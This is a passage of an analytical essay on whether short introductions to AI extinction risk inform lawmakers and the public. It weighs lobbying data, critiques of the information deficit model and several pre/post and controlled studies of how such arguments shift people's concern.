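Critics also doubt that a signature shows much conviction. A commenter on *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* said it would be better evidence if many lawmakers made AI takeover one of their core issues. Still, a half-hearted signature can make the next one easier, because colleagues see who signed but not why. Willingness to sign could therefore spread through a parliament much faster than understanding, which is a problem for the case that plain explanation is what is missing.

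### Who else is talking to lawmakers

Lawmakers hear from AI companies even if they never meet a campaigner. According to leticiagarcia, several people in Parliament said technology firms often lobbied them about the benefits of AI, and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks.

García Martínez takes her American figures from Mass_Driver, who counted 126 federal lobbyists for Amazon, 90 for Alphabet, 65 for Meta and 18 for OpenAI. The total of 299 is more than five times Mass_Driver's count of AI governance advocates. The comparison exaggerates the imbalance, since the companies also lobby on copyright, electricity and privacy, and Mass_Driver accepts that most of these lobbyists would have jobs even if nobody campaigned for AI safety. García Martínez adds that Silicon Valley companies and investors are raising up to $200 million for the 2026 midterm elections through two super PACs,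 which are funds that can spend without limit on US campaigns.

The main British figures come from lgonza and a co-author. They disclose that they belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and was founded with help from some of its staff, and that ControlAI commented on a draft. In official records of ministers' meetings from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025, they counted at least 530 meetings on AI with the industry, compared with about one for ControlAI. At the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, they found 8.7 industry voices for every voice from outside industry. The exact ratio is doubtful, because their table gives 314 industry meetings there and 28 non-industry voices, or about 11 to 1. They also point out that meeting companies is part of a minister's job, and that ControlAI mostly briefs backbenchers, whose meetings don't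 appear in the records.

*The current bottleneck is political will not research* reports that Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found a similar pattern in Brussels. Of the 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics.

These figures support the case for explanation only if ministers side with companies because they have heard only the companies' arguments. Ministers might also side with them because they offer investment and jobs. A minister could then understand the argument for extinction risk and still change nothing. One reader of leticiagarcia's post objected that if a small group can move officials with a briefing, lobbyists who have something to offer should be able to move them further. Another replied that lawmakers don't simply follow whoever reaches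 them first, and that a committed group can win. Wilson proposes going to the voters, because governments act when the public demands it. That would mean explaining the risk to millions of people, most of whom will never have a 45-minute briefing.

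## The case that short introductions cannot inform by themselves

Wilson's plan to take the argument to voters assumes that most people who understand it will agree with it. Researchers on science communication have largely abandoned the information deficit model, a similar assumption that scientists and governments once made about science in general. Surveys in the 1980s showed that many Europeans and Americans did not know basic scientific facts, and this ignorance seemed to explain their doubts about nuclear power and genetic engineering. The researchers' criticism of this model is one of four separate objections to relying on short introductions, and the others concern distortion, one-sidedness and hype.

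### Facts, values and trust

Critics of the deficit model argue that people judge a technology by their values, by what people like them think of it, and by whether they trust those in charge, as well as by the facts. The sociologist Brian Wynne, one of the earliest critics, has stressed trust. Marian, the imaginary councillor, doubted the regulators, so another booklet about neural networks would not have persuaded her to sign the petition for licensing. The critics also object that the model lets officials blame all opposition on ignorance and so dismiss objections that may be reasonable.

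*Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) pooled 193 nationally representative surveys from 40 countries to measure how closely people's knowledge of science is related to their attitudes towards it. Each survey had quiz questions, such as whether lasers work by focusing sound waves, and attitude questions, such as whether modern science does more harm than good. After adjusting for age, sex and education, people who scored one standard deviation higher on the quiz were on average only 0.08 standard deviations more favourable to science and technology. If both follow a bell curve, someone who knows more than 84% of the population would typically be more favourable than about 53% of it.

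This link is weak, but there is evidence that it is not zero. When Allum and colleagues added 200 imaginary results of exactly zero to their data, the average fell only to 0.05 and remained statistically significant. The average also combines very different subjects. General scientific knowledge had a link of 0.14 with attitudes to science as a whole, but almost none with attitudes to genetically modified food. When the quiz was about biology and genetics, the link with attitudes to modified food rose to about 0.07. Knowledge close to the subject therefore seems to matter more than general scientific knowledge.

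Opposite effects can also cancel out. Suppose half the people who study a crop technology become keener on it and the other half become more hostile. The average link between knowledge and support would be zero, even though learning had changed everyone's mind. Allum and colleagues cite a 1992 British study of agricultural biotechnology in which well-informed people held both the most positive and the most negative views.

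Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis*, looked for the same link in a 2018 survey of about 149,000 people in 144 countries. They found it in every country except Morocco, with an adjusted size of 0.158. The survey measured knowledge with only three questions, one of which asked people whether they had understood a definition they had just heard. Such a crude measure would normally make the link look weaker than it is, so the true link may be somewhat stronger.

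Neither team could show that knowledge causes favourable attitudes, since people who like science may read more about it. Sturgis and colleagues add that experiments that gave people information have had mixed results at best. They also cite studies in which knowledge made people more favourable on average but had no effect, or the opposite effect, among conservatives or religious people.

The direction of the link is also a problem for campaigners. Under the deficit model, knowledge makes people more favourable to technology, but campaigners want their readers to become more worried. If AI followed the general pattern, people who learned more about it would become slightly more favourable to it. It may not follow that pattern, since Sturgis and colleagues mention a study of biofuels in which people who knew more about the science saw greater risks.

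Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* has more direct evidence. Rethink Priorities is a research organisation, and its write-up partly advises on how to communicate AI risk, so the organisation has an interest in finding objections that better communication could answer. In 2023 it asked 1,101 US adults on Prolific whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 22-word statement, and why. Two researchers then sorted the explanations of the 342 people who disagreed, some of whom gave more than one reason.

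| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 | Could facts about AI answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | Sometimes, if the person thinks AI is a distant problem |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% | Depends on the reason behind it |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% | Partly, though experts disagree about the timing |
| People will stay in control of AI | 9% | Often |
| AI has benefits | 9% | Rarely, since AI can be both useful and dangerous |
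| AI is not capable of it, for example because it has no feelings | 5% | Often |

Rethink Priorities measured the shares but did not test whether facts would change anyone's mind, so the last column is an informed guess. The most common reason is one of the hardest to answer with facts about AI, because a person who cares most about climate change can learn how engineers train AI systems and still put climate change first. Younger people gave this reason more often than older people (43% versus 28%).

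Still, values explain only part of the 36%. About a fifth of the people who gave that reason also said that AI was not a threat yet, and evidence of rapid progress could change that belief. Others rejected the sentence because it ranks AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but they might still support regulating AI.

At most about 14% said that people would stay in control or that AI was not capable of such harm. Many of them thought that software only does what someone has programmed it to do, the same mistake García Martínez met in Parliament. A short introduction is well suited to correcting this. But as Rethink Priorities points out, the reasons people give may be rationalisations, and someone who loses one objection may find another. The sample was also small and not weighted to match the population.

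Defenders of short introductions can reply that the critics have shown only that facts are not enough, and that facts can still be useful. Nobody can weigh AI against climate change without having heard what the danger is supposed to be. An introduction also supplies the kind of specific knowledge that, in the data on genetically modified food, correlated more closely with attitudes than general knowledge did. This reply seems right, but it supports only modest hopes, and not the conclusion Wilson drew from talking to friends, that scepticism about AI risk comes from misunderstanding rather than disagreement.

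### What happens when people pass an idea on

Even a good explanation can change as it spreads. Vaughan (2017) made this argument for the Centre for Effective Altruism in *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*, where "fidelity" means how much of an idea's detail survives when people pass it on. In the children's game of telephone, for example, players whisper a message along a line, and the last player announces something very different from the original.

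The effective altruism movement had learned this from experience. Some members argued that certain people could do more good by taking a well-paid job and donating much of their salary. One headline turned this into "Join Wall Street. Save the world." People then described effective altruism to its own members as though it consisted of earning as much as possible and giving it away.

According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Models of Community Building*, ideas are likely to be conveyed more accurately when there is room for more ideas or nuance and the audience can respond. A long conversation meets both conditions and a news item neither, so the Centre favoured meetings and detailed research articles over the mass media. By the same standard, ControlAI's briefings should do better than its web pages, because a parliamentarian can interrupt a briefer who is unclear.

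Part of the worry is that people who first hear a crude version of an idea may reject it and then ignore the careful version. Suppose a third of the 1,000 people in a small town would accept a careful explanation of AI risk. A lurid headline reaches them first, persuading 50 and putting 400 off the subject permanently. The other 550 later hear the careful explanation, and a third of them, about 183, accept it. That makes 233 supporters, instead of the 333 the careful explanation would have won alone. These numbers are invented, and the fidelity model is based on reasoning and examples. Estimating the size of the effect would require measuring how many people a crude message puts off.

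Detail about AI risk has also been lost in retelling, with loss of control reduced to a few sentences in the summary of the *International AI Safety Report* and omitted from the Australian government's page. But staying silent doesn't preserve the detail either. *Why we're getting the fidelity model wrong*, by someone who has trained more than 500 activists in using social media, accepts most of the model but rejects the conclusion that the movement should avoid such platforms. If a movement doesn't explain itself there, others will, working from second-hand versions. The author calls the post an unpolished draft and relies mainly on personal experience.

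The Centre for Effective Altruism has since moved in the same direction. In *Stewardship*, a strategy published in 2025, its chief executive wrote that the movement, including the Centre, had under-invested in external communications and "let critics define us". The chief executive does not blame the fidelity model for this. Part of the damage to the movement's reputation came from its association with FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had funded much of the movement's growth before collapsing.

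This reply works well for AI risk, because films and headlines will spread crude versions of the subject whatever specialists do. A decent 16-minute article is better than leaving the subject to films and headlines. But the reply doesn't show that 16 minutes is enough, so it is only a reason to write better introductions and link them to something longer.

### Advocates in a dispute among experts

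To understand a risk, people need to know what experts dispute about it. An advocate can explain the danger clearly and still leave readers thinking that no serious researcher disagrees.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University do disagree. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They accept that AI may transform society as those technologies did, but reject the tendency they see in both optimists and pessimists to treat it as a separate species. They use "normal" to describe AI today, to predict its foreseeable future and to recommend how people should treat it. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025) introduced the essay as a challenge to the idea of AI as an existential threat.

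Narayanan gives part of the reasoning in his slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*. Researchers first develop a method, companies then build products with it, and people and organisations gradually adopt the products and adapt to them. He sees a big gap between models and products, and argues that tests of a model do not show whether a product based on it is useful. A model could therefore do extremely well in a test without changing much in the average office.

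An introduction faithful to Narayanan and Kapoor's view would probably explain these stages before mentioning superintelligence, which it would present as a forecast that many researchers doubt. Its policy advice would be different too. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply by oliviahelens, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make reducing uncertainty a main goal and to rely on resilience, which broadly means the ability to absorb harm and recover from it. They also warn that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence will make things worse if AI turns out to be normal. Someone who had read only ControlAI's web page would know that the group wants a ban on superintelligence, but not that prominent researchers think such measures could do harm.

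*The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, a blunter essay in Noema magazine, calls extinction from a rogue AI "an extremely unlikely scenario" that depends on dubious assumptions and faces many physical obstacles. It concedes that discussing this risk draws the attention of policymakers and the public to AI safety, but warns that such an emotive subject could backfire.

An advocate might answer that readers know who is talking to them and can look up the other side. Lawmakers also hear constantly from technology companies. But company lobbyists mostly talk about the benefits of AI, which is not the argument Narayanan and Kapoor make. Newcomers may not come across the middle position by chance either. According to an article in Quartz, researchers who expect neither salvation nor extinction rarely get attention because their views lack dramatic appeal.

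An introduction can be both short and fair. The Federation of American Scientists' booklet describes the main camps, while the longer *A case for AI safety* barely mentions dissent. So one-sidedness seems to be a choice writers make rather than a result of limited space.

An introduction can be fair without giving every view the same space. oliviahelens thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but that this is the wrong question, and that it matters more whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has. A fair introduction could explain in a few sentences that the two sides disagree about how AI will develop and about which questions matter most. Some readers might then find the case for extinction risk less persuasive, and experiments with counterarguments can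 test this, but they would understand the dispute better.

### Whether warnings advertise the product

Anyone who warns that AI could end the world is also claiming that it is extraordinarily powerful. *The AI Con* (2025), by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, makes this criticism and treats predictions of doom and promises of utopia as two forms of the same hype. The 22-word statement is easy to criticize in this way because the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it while their companies were building the technology. An investor could read it as a sign that these companies will soon be worth a great deal. A legislator might conclude that only their engineers understand AI well enough to advise on the rules.

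The usual reply is that people with no product to sell say the same. Geoffrey Hinton, who also signed the statement, left Google in 2023, saying he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, even though he expected this to cost him equity worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take back equity that former staff had already earned, but he didn't know that when he refused. Retired scientists and former employees can be wrong, and they may overrate the importance of a field they helped to build. But Kokotajlo was willing to lose most of his family's wealth, which is hard to explain if his aim was to promote OpenAI's products.

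The reply addresses the suspicion that everyone who issues these warnings is insincere, but not the possibility that sincere warnings also work as advertising. Hinton's opinion may impress investors even more than a chief executive's because he has less to gain. Ngo's claim that some people responded to warnings about AI by starting AI companies is a version of this worry, and it doesn't require anyone to have acted in bad faith. To show that warnings help to sell AI, critics would need evidence that the warnings raise investment or sales, which is much harder to collect than a list of signatories.

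The criticism is not evidence about whether AI is dangerous, because a company can profit from a true claim. It is more useful as advice to writers, who can avoid relying on people with shares in AI companies. For example, *A case for AI safety* could add one sentence of independent forecasts to the company leaders' predictions, which would make the article seem less promotional.

### What the sceptics would do instead

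Opponents of the deficit model generally prefer dialogue, and few of them want people to hear less about AI. In a dialogue, members of the public put questions to experts, and the experts learn what people are worried about. A campaigner who talked with Marian this way would discover that she objects to the licensing office but not to the argument about AI. They could then discuss who would run the office, who would audit it and how to keep the companies from influencing it. She might still refuse to sign, but the conversation might help the campaigner improve the proposal.

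Sceptics who mainly worry about one-sidedness want balanced materials. Writers could ask someone from each camp to check how they have described its views. They could also say what evidence would change each side's mind, which is one of the questions in the Federation of American Scientists' booklet.

A citizens' assembly allows longer deliberation. Organisers choose perhaps a hundred people by lot and bring them together for several days. Members hear from experts who disagree, question them, discuss the issue among themselves and then make recommendations. This gives them time to correct misunderstandings. Even if their understanding doesn't improve, they can bring their own values to the decision.

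However, these methods take a lot of time for each person they reach. A half-hour conversation with each of a million voters would take 500,000 hours, or about a year's work for 280 full-time staff. That is five times as many full-time advocates as Mass_Driver counted in all of US AI governance. An assembly reaches even fewer people directly, and everyone else has to rely on a summary of what it decided. Its members also need something to read before the first session, and most will have no background in AI.

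## Whether a short introduction changes what lay people believe

Members of a citizens' assembly who read an introduction to AI risk before their first session will probably arrive slightly more worried about AI. In nearly every direct test since 2016, average concern rose straight after people read or heard an argument that AI is dangerous, usually by a few points on a scale of 100. Most of the researchers could not tell how much of the rise the argument itself caused, and they measured concern rather than understanding.

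### Why a rise can mislead

Suppose forty people go to a talk on AI risk at their town library. On average, they put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% before the talk and 27% afterwards. The talk may not have caused all of that increase.

One problem is the lack of a comparison group. A pre/post survey puts the same questions to the same people before and after a talk, and their answers may change just because they have had an hour to think. If forty similar people heard a talk about garden birds instead and their answers rose by three points, only about four points of the rise after the AI talk would be due to the talk itself. Without that comparison, the survey can't show how much of the rise the AI talk caused.

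After hearing someone argue that AI is dangerous, people may also say they are more worried than they are, because they think the researchers want that answer. This is called a demand effect. Comparing them with the people at the bird talk doesn't solve this problem, because that group has no hint of which answer the researchers want. Even an experiment with a good comparison group can therefore overstate how much people's beliefs changed.

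Self-selection is different because it affects whom the result applies to. The people who chose to come to the library may be more open to the argument than their neighbours. They also chose whether to fill in the second form. If the listeners who hated the talk went home early, the average would rise without anyone changing their mind.

### Articles and videos

The Existential Risk Observatory's *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* summarises a 2023 paper by Alexia Georgiadis, who worked with the group. She recruited 500 American and Dutch adults on Prolific, in ten surveys of 50 people, and showed them news articles or videos, including a CNN clip about Stephen Hawking's warnings, a video of Elon Musk and a Vox article billed as explaining the case for AI risk in 500 words. Before and after, participants answered the group's open question about likely causes of human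 extinction and estimated the chance that AI would cause it within a century. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

The group also reports that awareness increased among an average of 40% of participants, ranging from 26% to 64% across items. This figure is much less informative. Someone who watches a clip about AI causing extinction, and names AI as a possible cause of extinction a few minutes later, may only be remembering the clip. Also, as a reader of the summary pointed out, when a participant's estimate went down, Georgiadis recorded no effect instead of a negative one. Suppose 100 people forget their first estimate and guess again, and 30 guess higher, 30 lower and 40 the same. Even if the average stayed the same, awareness would have risen among 30% of them by this method.

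The 6.8-point rise in the average estimate doesn't have that flaw, because decreases offset increases. But the survey had no comparison group, its purpose was obvious, and the organisation behind it thinks it "imperative" to educate the public about this risk. Another reader warned that Prolific's users are unusually liberal and well educated. Videos raised estimates by 4.8 points more than articles did, though the items also differed in speaker and length. One reader suspected that length explained part of the difference, but the Existential Risk Observatory had no time to check. Its follow-up, *AI X-risk in the News*, also compared people's answers before and after a media item.

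Another objection was that giving more people "a new nightmare to stress them out" shouldn't count as success. The group replied that people can handle the emotion and have a right to know about the risk. That seems a fair defence of telling people, but it doesn't show that 20.3% is a more accurate estimate than 13.5%.

### How much depends on the question

Katja Grace and Nathan Young ran four polls for AI Impacts, a research group, with about 570 Americans in total and 500 in the main round. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power, read one of eleven short arguments, and then estimated it again. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, Grace and Young (2024) call the work "small and scrappy" and say they did no careful error checking.

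In the first poll, 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 did not change it, even though many of those who lowered it said they found the argument fairly compelling. If people were raising or lowering their estimates at random, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. Grace and Young eventually attributed the result to the counterarguments they had listed under each argument. When they removed these in later rounds, more people raised their estimates than lowered them.

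The explanation is plausible but not certain, because the text changed between rounds and people weren't randomly assigned to see the counterarguments or not. If it is right, an introduction that includes counterarguments might leave readers less worried than when they started, which is a problem for anyone who wants introductions to be both fair and alarming. A campaigner who noticed this would be tempted to leave the counterarguments out. A reader suggested following each counterargument with a reply. As the reader admitted, this might only shift beliefs back the other way, but people would at least see more of the argument.

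Even without counterarguments, people's answers changed very little in the main round. About 20% of people raised their answer, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same, and the average rose by about 1.3 points. With 500 people, that is roughly 100 up and 75 down, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about 7% of the time.

One of the eleven arguments was a control. The same heading as the others introduced it as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but the text said only that AI might contribute a lot to producing music. It was among the three worst at raising estimates, as a control should be, but participants rated it third most compelling. Perhaps they thought it was a good argument about music, but in that case a high rating for a text about extinction may not mean much either. One participant rated an argument four out of five but cut their estimate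 from 26% to zero.

People's estimates also depended on how they entered them. Some typed a number, some moved a slider and others clicked a button for a range. Those with buttons gave substantially lower estimates before reading anything. Young attributes this to the buttons for "less than 1%" and "1 to 5%" making low answers look acceptable. People with sliders changed their estimates more in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. Most people don't already have a probability of human extinction in mind, and some seem to have made one up to suit the answer format.

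The argument from expert opinion did worst, although many introductions rely on it. It mentioned, for example, that experts put a 5% chance on extinction, but participants in the survey had started with an average estimate of 24% and a median of 11%. Another reader guessed that they had simply moved towards the experts' number. If so, the text informed them that experts were less worried than they were, and it is hard to see why that would be a failure unless the aim was to raise concern.

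Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, reports far more dramatic results from an even shorter test. The sample was 100 Americans, of whom 80 came from Prolific and 20 were Wilson's friends and family. Each read one of four texts:

- a summary of experts' worries
- an explanation of how AI systems can pursue their goals too literally
- an analogy in which an eight-year-old has to hire an adult to run a trillion-dollar company
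- a story in which people gradually lose control of AI

People took three minutes on average to read the text and answer the questions. They then said whether the reading had left them less concerned about catastrophic risks, equally concerned, or slightly, moderately or much more concerned.

Wilson gives two main figures for concern. Of all 100 people, 79% became more concerned (27% slightly, 31% moderately and 21% much more). Wilson also says that 52% became moderately or much more concerned, but quotes this figure only for the people who read about the eight-year-old, of whom 44% chose "moderately" and 8% "much". Each text had 25 readers, so this is 13 people. The share for the whole sample happens to be 52% too.

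Grace and Young asked people for an estimate twice, and 20% raised it. Wilson asked people whether the text had changed their concern, and 79% said they had become more concerned. Neither figure shows how much anyone's view changed. The texts were different too, but the gap is so wide that the difference in questions probably explains a lot of it. Wilson did not measure concern beforehand, relied on people to judge how much the text had affected them, and offered three answers for being more concerned and only one for being less.

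Wilson also mistakenly takes a statistic called Cohen's f, with a value of 0.228, to mean that the reading had a moderate effect on concern. This value measures how much the results differed between the four texts, so it can't show what reading any of them did compared with reading nothing. The story did best and the explanation of literal goals did worst, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

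Wilson presents the study as a pilot and names the small sample as its main limitation. A larger sample would help rank the texts, but with the same question and no comparison group, it would otherwise only make the 79% figure more precise. Wilson, who wants a mass movement, also had a stake in the result. In a later comment, Wilson mentions working with the AI Safety Awareness Foundation on workshops for people with no technical background.

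### The Harvard event

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the most detailed pre/post survey, conducted at a public lecture at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of MIRI, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares were therefore assessing how well their own event persuaded people, though they are fairly open about the study's limits.

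Attendees scanned a code and answered questions anonymously before and after the event. The main question was how likely they thought AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, if companies carried on largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, such as 40 to 60%. Of about 180 attendees, 129 answered beforehand and 113 afterwards, and Kestin and Soares could match both sets of answers for 89 people.

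The average estimate among those 89 rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most (54) stayed in the same range, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The median, which Kestin and Soares lead with, makes the change sound much bigger than it was, rising from 50% to 70%. They gave each range the value of its midpoint, so the median could only jump from one midpoint to another. A move from 59% to 61% would count as a rise of 20 points.

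Newcomers moved the most:

| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(The remaining person had heard nothing about the subject.) This is roughly what one would expect if the event supplied information, because people who already knew the arguments had less to learn. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may also have better appreciated the counterarguments. Kestin had asked, for example, whether AI systems that learn from human writing might more easily understand what people want. But only two of the ten experts changed their views, which is too few to support any theory about experts.

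The pattern among newcomers is stronger, though it also depends on a small group, as the 60% is only nine people. The organisers also asked about familiarity only after the event, when listeners who had just heard a surprising argument might decide they had known little about the subject before. That would put some of the people whose views changed most into the "a little" row.

Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second, perhaps because they left early, lost interest or found the second code too much trouble. The average rise among the 89 matched people was 6.4 points. If none of the other 40 changed their mind, the average rise across all 129 people would be about 4.4 points, nearly a third smaller.

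The 40 people who dropped out could also have become less worried. To cancel the rise completely, they would have had to lower their estimates by about 14 points each, which seems unlikely when only 6 of the 89 who stayed moved down at all. Dropout probably explains some of the measured rise, but not all of it.

Self-selection matters more. These people chose to attend a talk about a book with "Everyone Dies" in its title. Before Soares spoke, they put the risk at 50.5% on average, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2% and a median of 5%. And 93% of the audience already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of US voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Some of this difference comes from the wording, since the audience was asked to assume that companies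 would carry on unimpeded and the 2023 researchers were not, and some comes from three years of progress in AI. Even so, the audience was clearly not representative of the public.

Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt social pressure to report a higher risk after the talk, and that anonymous answers reduce this pressure without removing it. They still treat the changes as real changes of belief, partly because people whose estimates moved up also tended to report more confidence. This is weak support, because someone carried away by a good speaker, or trying to be agreeable, could easily raise both answers. Kestin and Soares also calculate that the data are 3,734 times more likely if people tended to move up than if they were equally likely to move either way. This rules out chance fairly convincingly, but the ratio would be the same if people had raised their estimates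 out of politeness.

Kestin raised objections for much of the event's 35 minutes, and the audience's average still went up. Soares could answer those objections, whereas the counterarguments in the first AI Impacts poll came last, with no reply. Objections may reduce concern mainly when nobody replies to them. This is only a guess, because the two audiences were so different, but an experimenter could test it cheaply by giving some readers the objections alone and others the objections with replies.

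### Tests with a comparison group

The oldest of these tests was better designed than most later ones. In *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016), Scott Alexander of the blog Slate Star Codex describes asking more than 3,000 of his readers to read one of five essays, assigned by the last digit of their birth date. Four essays argued that AI was a serious risk, and the fifth was an unrelated essay about whether we live in a simulation. Alexander had removed the authors' names, and only about 10% of readers were fairly sure who had written their essay.

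Concern rose by an average of 0.5 points on a scale from 1 to 10. Readers of the four AI essays ended up significantly more concerned than readers of the fifth, so the rise wasn't just a result of taking a survey. The differences between the four essays were small enough to be due to chance. Lyle Cantor, who wrote one of them, pointed out that his was about a fifth as long as the others and had done nearly as well. Several readers told him it was the dullest, but its result is mildly encouraging for people who write short introductions.

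Alexander worried about demand effects, so he surveyed only half the sample beforehand, leaving the other half with no earlier answer to raise. Surveying people beforehand made little difference. But a reader replied that people might still be agreeing with the essay because someone they liked had asked them to read it, and wondered whether a less popular blogger would get the same result. Comparing the two halves can't rule this out, and Alexander had no good answer except to ask again much later, when people might have forgotten which essay they had read.

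His readers were also unusual, in that only about 2% had never heard of the debate on AI risk and 60% already knew it fairly well. Those with only "a little familiarity" rose by 0.8 points, which was not reliably different from the average of 0.5. So his group of about 1,000 people gives at best weak support to the finding that newcomers move most, which looks clear in the Harvard group of 15.

A later experiment, described in Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, comes closer to testing an ordinary introduction on lay people. The experiment, from a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles on AI risk. All three articles explained that future AI might lead to catastrophe through misuse or loss of control, but they differed in how hopeful they were. After reading the most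 frightening one, 9% rated the risk to human existence "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who rated it "extremely low" was a third of the control group's. Readers of all three articles were more likely than the control group to support a federal agency to regulate AI.

Johanna asks readers to treat the results with caution, having "tested too many things without robust hypotheses". When a researcher compares many outcomes, a few will look impressive by chance. This criticism matters less for the broad finding, because all the measures of existential risk moved in the same direction. Lightspeed Grants helped pay for the study, and Johanna says the money made the sample large and diverse enough, but a diverse sample can still differ substantially from the population.

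The largest experiments tested news headlines, which are much shorter than an introduction. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, registered their hypotheses before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out chance results afterwards. Some participants saw five headlines, each with a line or two of text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others saw headlines about present harms or benefits, and a control group saw none.

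People who saw the headlines about existential risk rated AI as more capable of causing such a catastrophe than the control group did, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the difference was 0.31 points and was no longer statistically significant once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. So the answer format matters here too. Hoes and Gilardi recruited participants through Prolific and balanced the samples for gender and political ideology, but the samples weren't representative of either country in other ways, such as age or education.

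The results are easier to compare if each rise is expressed as a fraction of the answer scale's range. The table leaves out Wilson's study, which has no baseline, and Johanna's, whose summary gives shares of people instead of an average.

| Test | People | Material | Comparison group | Average rise, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slate Star Codex | More than 3,000 blog readers | One essay | Readers of an unrelated essay | 6% |
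| Existential Risk Observatory | 500 American and Dutch adults | An article or video | None | 7% |
| Grace and Young, main round | 500 Americans | One short argument | Readers of an argument about music | 1% |
| Kestin and Soares | 89 people at a lecture | An hour of talk and questions | None | 6% |
| Hoes and Gilardi | 7,800 Americans in two experiments | Five headlines | People who saw no headlines | 3 to 7% |

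Only the last row compares readers directly with a control group, and the others give the change from before to after. The questions also differ, so these results don't show that five headlines work as well as an hour with Nate Soares. Still, the tests with comparison groups did find differences, which suggests that short arguments raise concern a little. The rises at Harvard and in the Observatory's surveys are probably not all due to politeness. But when people had to rate the risk, no test found anything like the 79% in Wilson's pilot.

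As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published an experiment that gave a complete short introduction to a representative sample of the public and compared them with a control group. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a study that randomly assigned participants to read about AI safety or an ordinary technology article, but the participants were AI experts. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups of liberals and conservatives, which show how people react to a message but not what they would have thought without it.

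Such an experiment would not be hard to run. Half the participants would read something like the 16-minute *A case for AI safety*, and the other half would read an article of the same length on another subject. To make participants less likely to give the answers they think the researchers want, a different organisation could ask about AI a week or two later, in a survey that didn't mention the reading and also covered several other topics. If people's estimates typically differ from the average by about 25 points (a rough guess), the researchers would need around 1,100 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a true difference of three points.

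Wilson paid $125.71 for 80 responses, or about $1.57 each. At that price, 2,200 responses would cost roughly $3,500. A representative sample, a longer text and a second survey would make the study several times more expensive, but the total would still be small compared with the cost of a campaign.

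## Whether to begin with extinction or with everyday harms

Anyone writing an article for such an experiment must choose an opening, and campaigners who want the public to hear about AI risk disagree about which to use. Some would open with the possibility that AI kills everyone, because they fear that most. Others would open with jobs, children or mental health, because readers already care about those.

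### The case for naming extinction

Nate Soares thinks people who fear extinction should say so openly. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he argues that listeners notice when a speaker is embarrassed by a belief, and then treat the belief as embarrassing. He also thinks a softened message can make people suspicious, because the proposed remedy looks too small for the danger.

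Soares gives the example of SB 1047, a California bill that, as he describes it, would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. The legislature weakened and passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it. Around that time, politicians such as J.D. Vance were saying that AI regulation would protect the big technology companies from new competitors. Soares concludes that these politicians never understood the bill as a response to a threat to human survival. The request for a yearly report might well seem "fishy" to an outsider, since people who really expected everyone to die would be unlikely to ask for one.

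A friend of Soares who helped write the bill drew the opposite lesson, that the bill was slightly too controversial and might have become law if it had required less. Soares admits that the episode fits both views.

He also describes a dinner with an elected official, where he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest claim they made was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, and that this could start within three years. The story shows that a cautious speaker can say less than the listener already believes, but one dinner can't show how often that happens.

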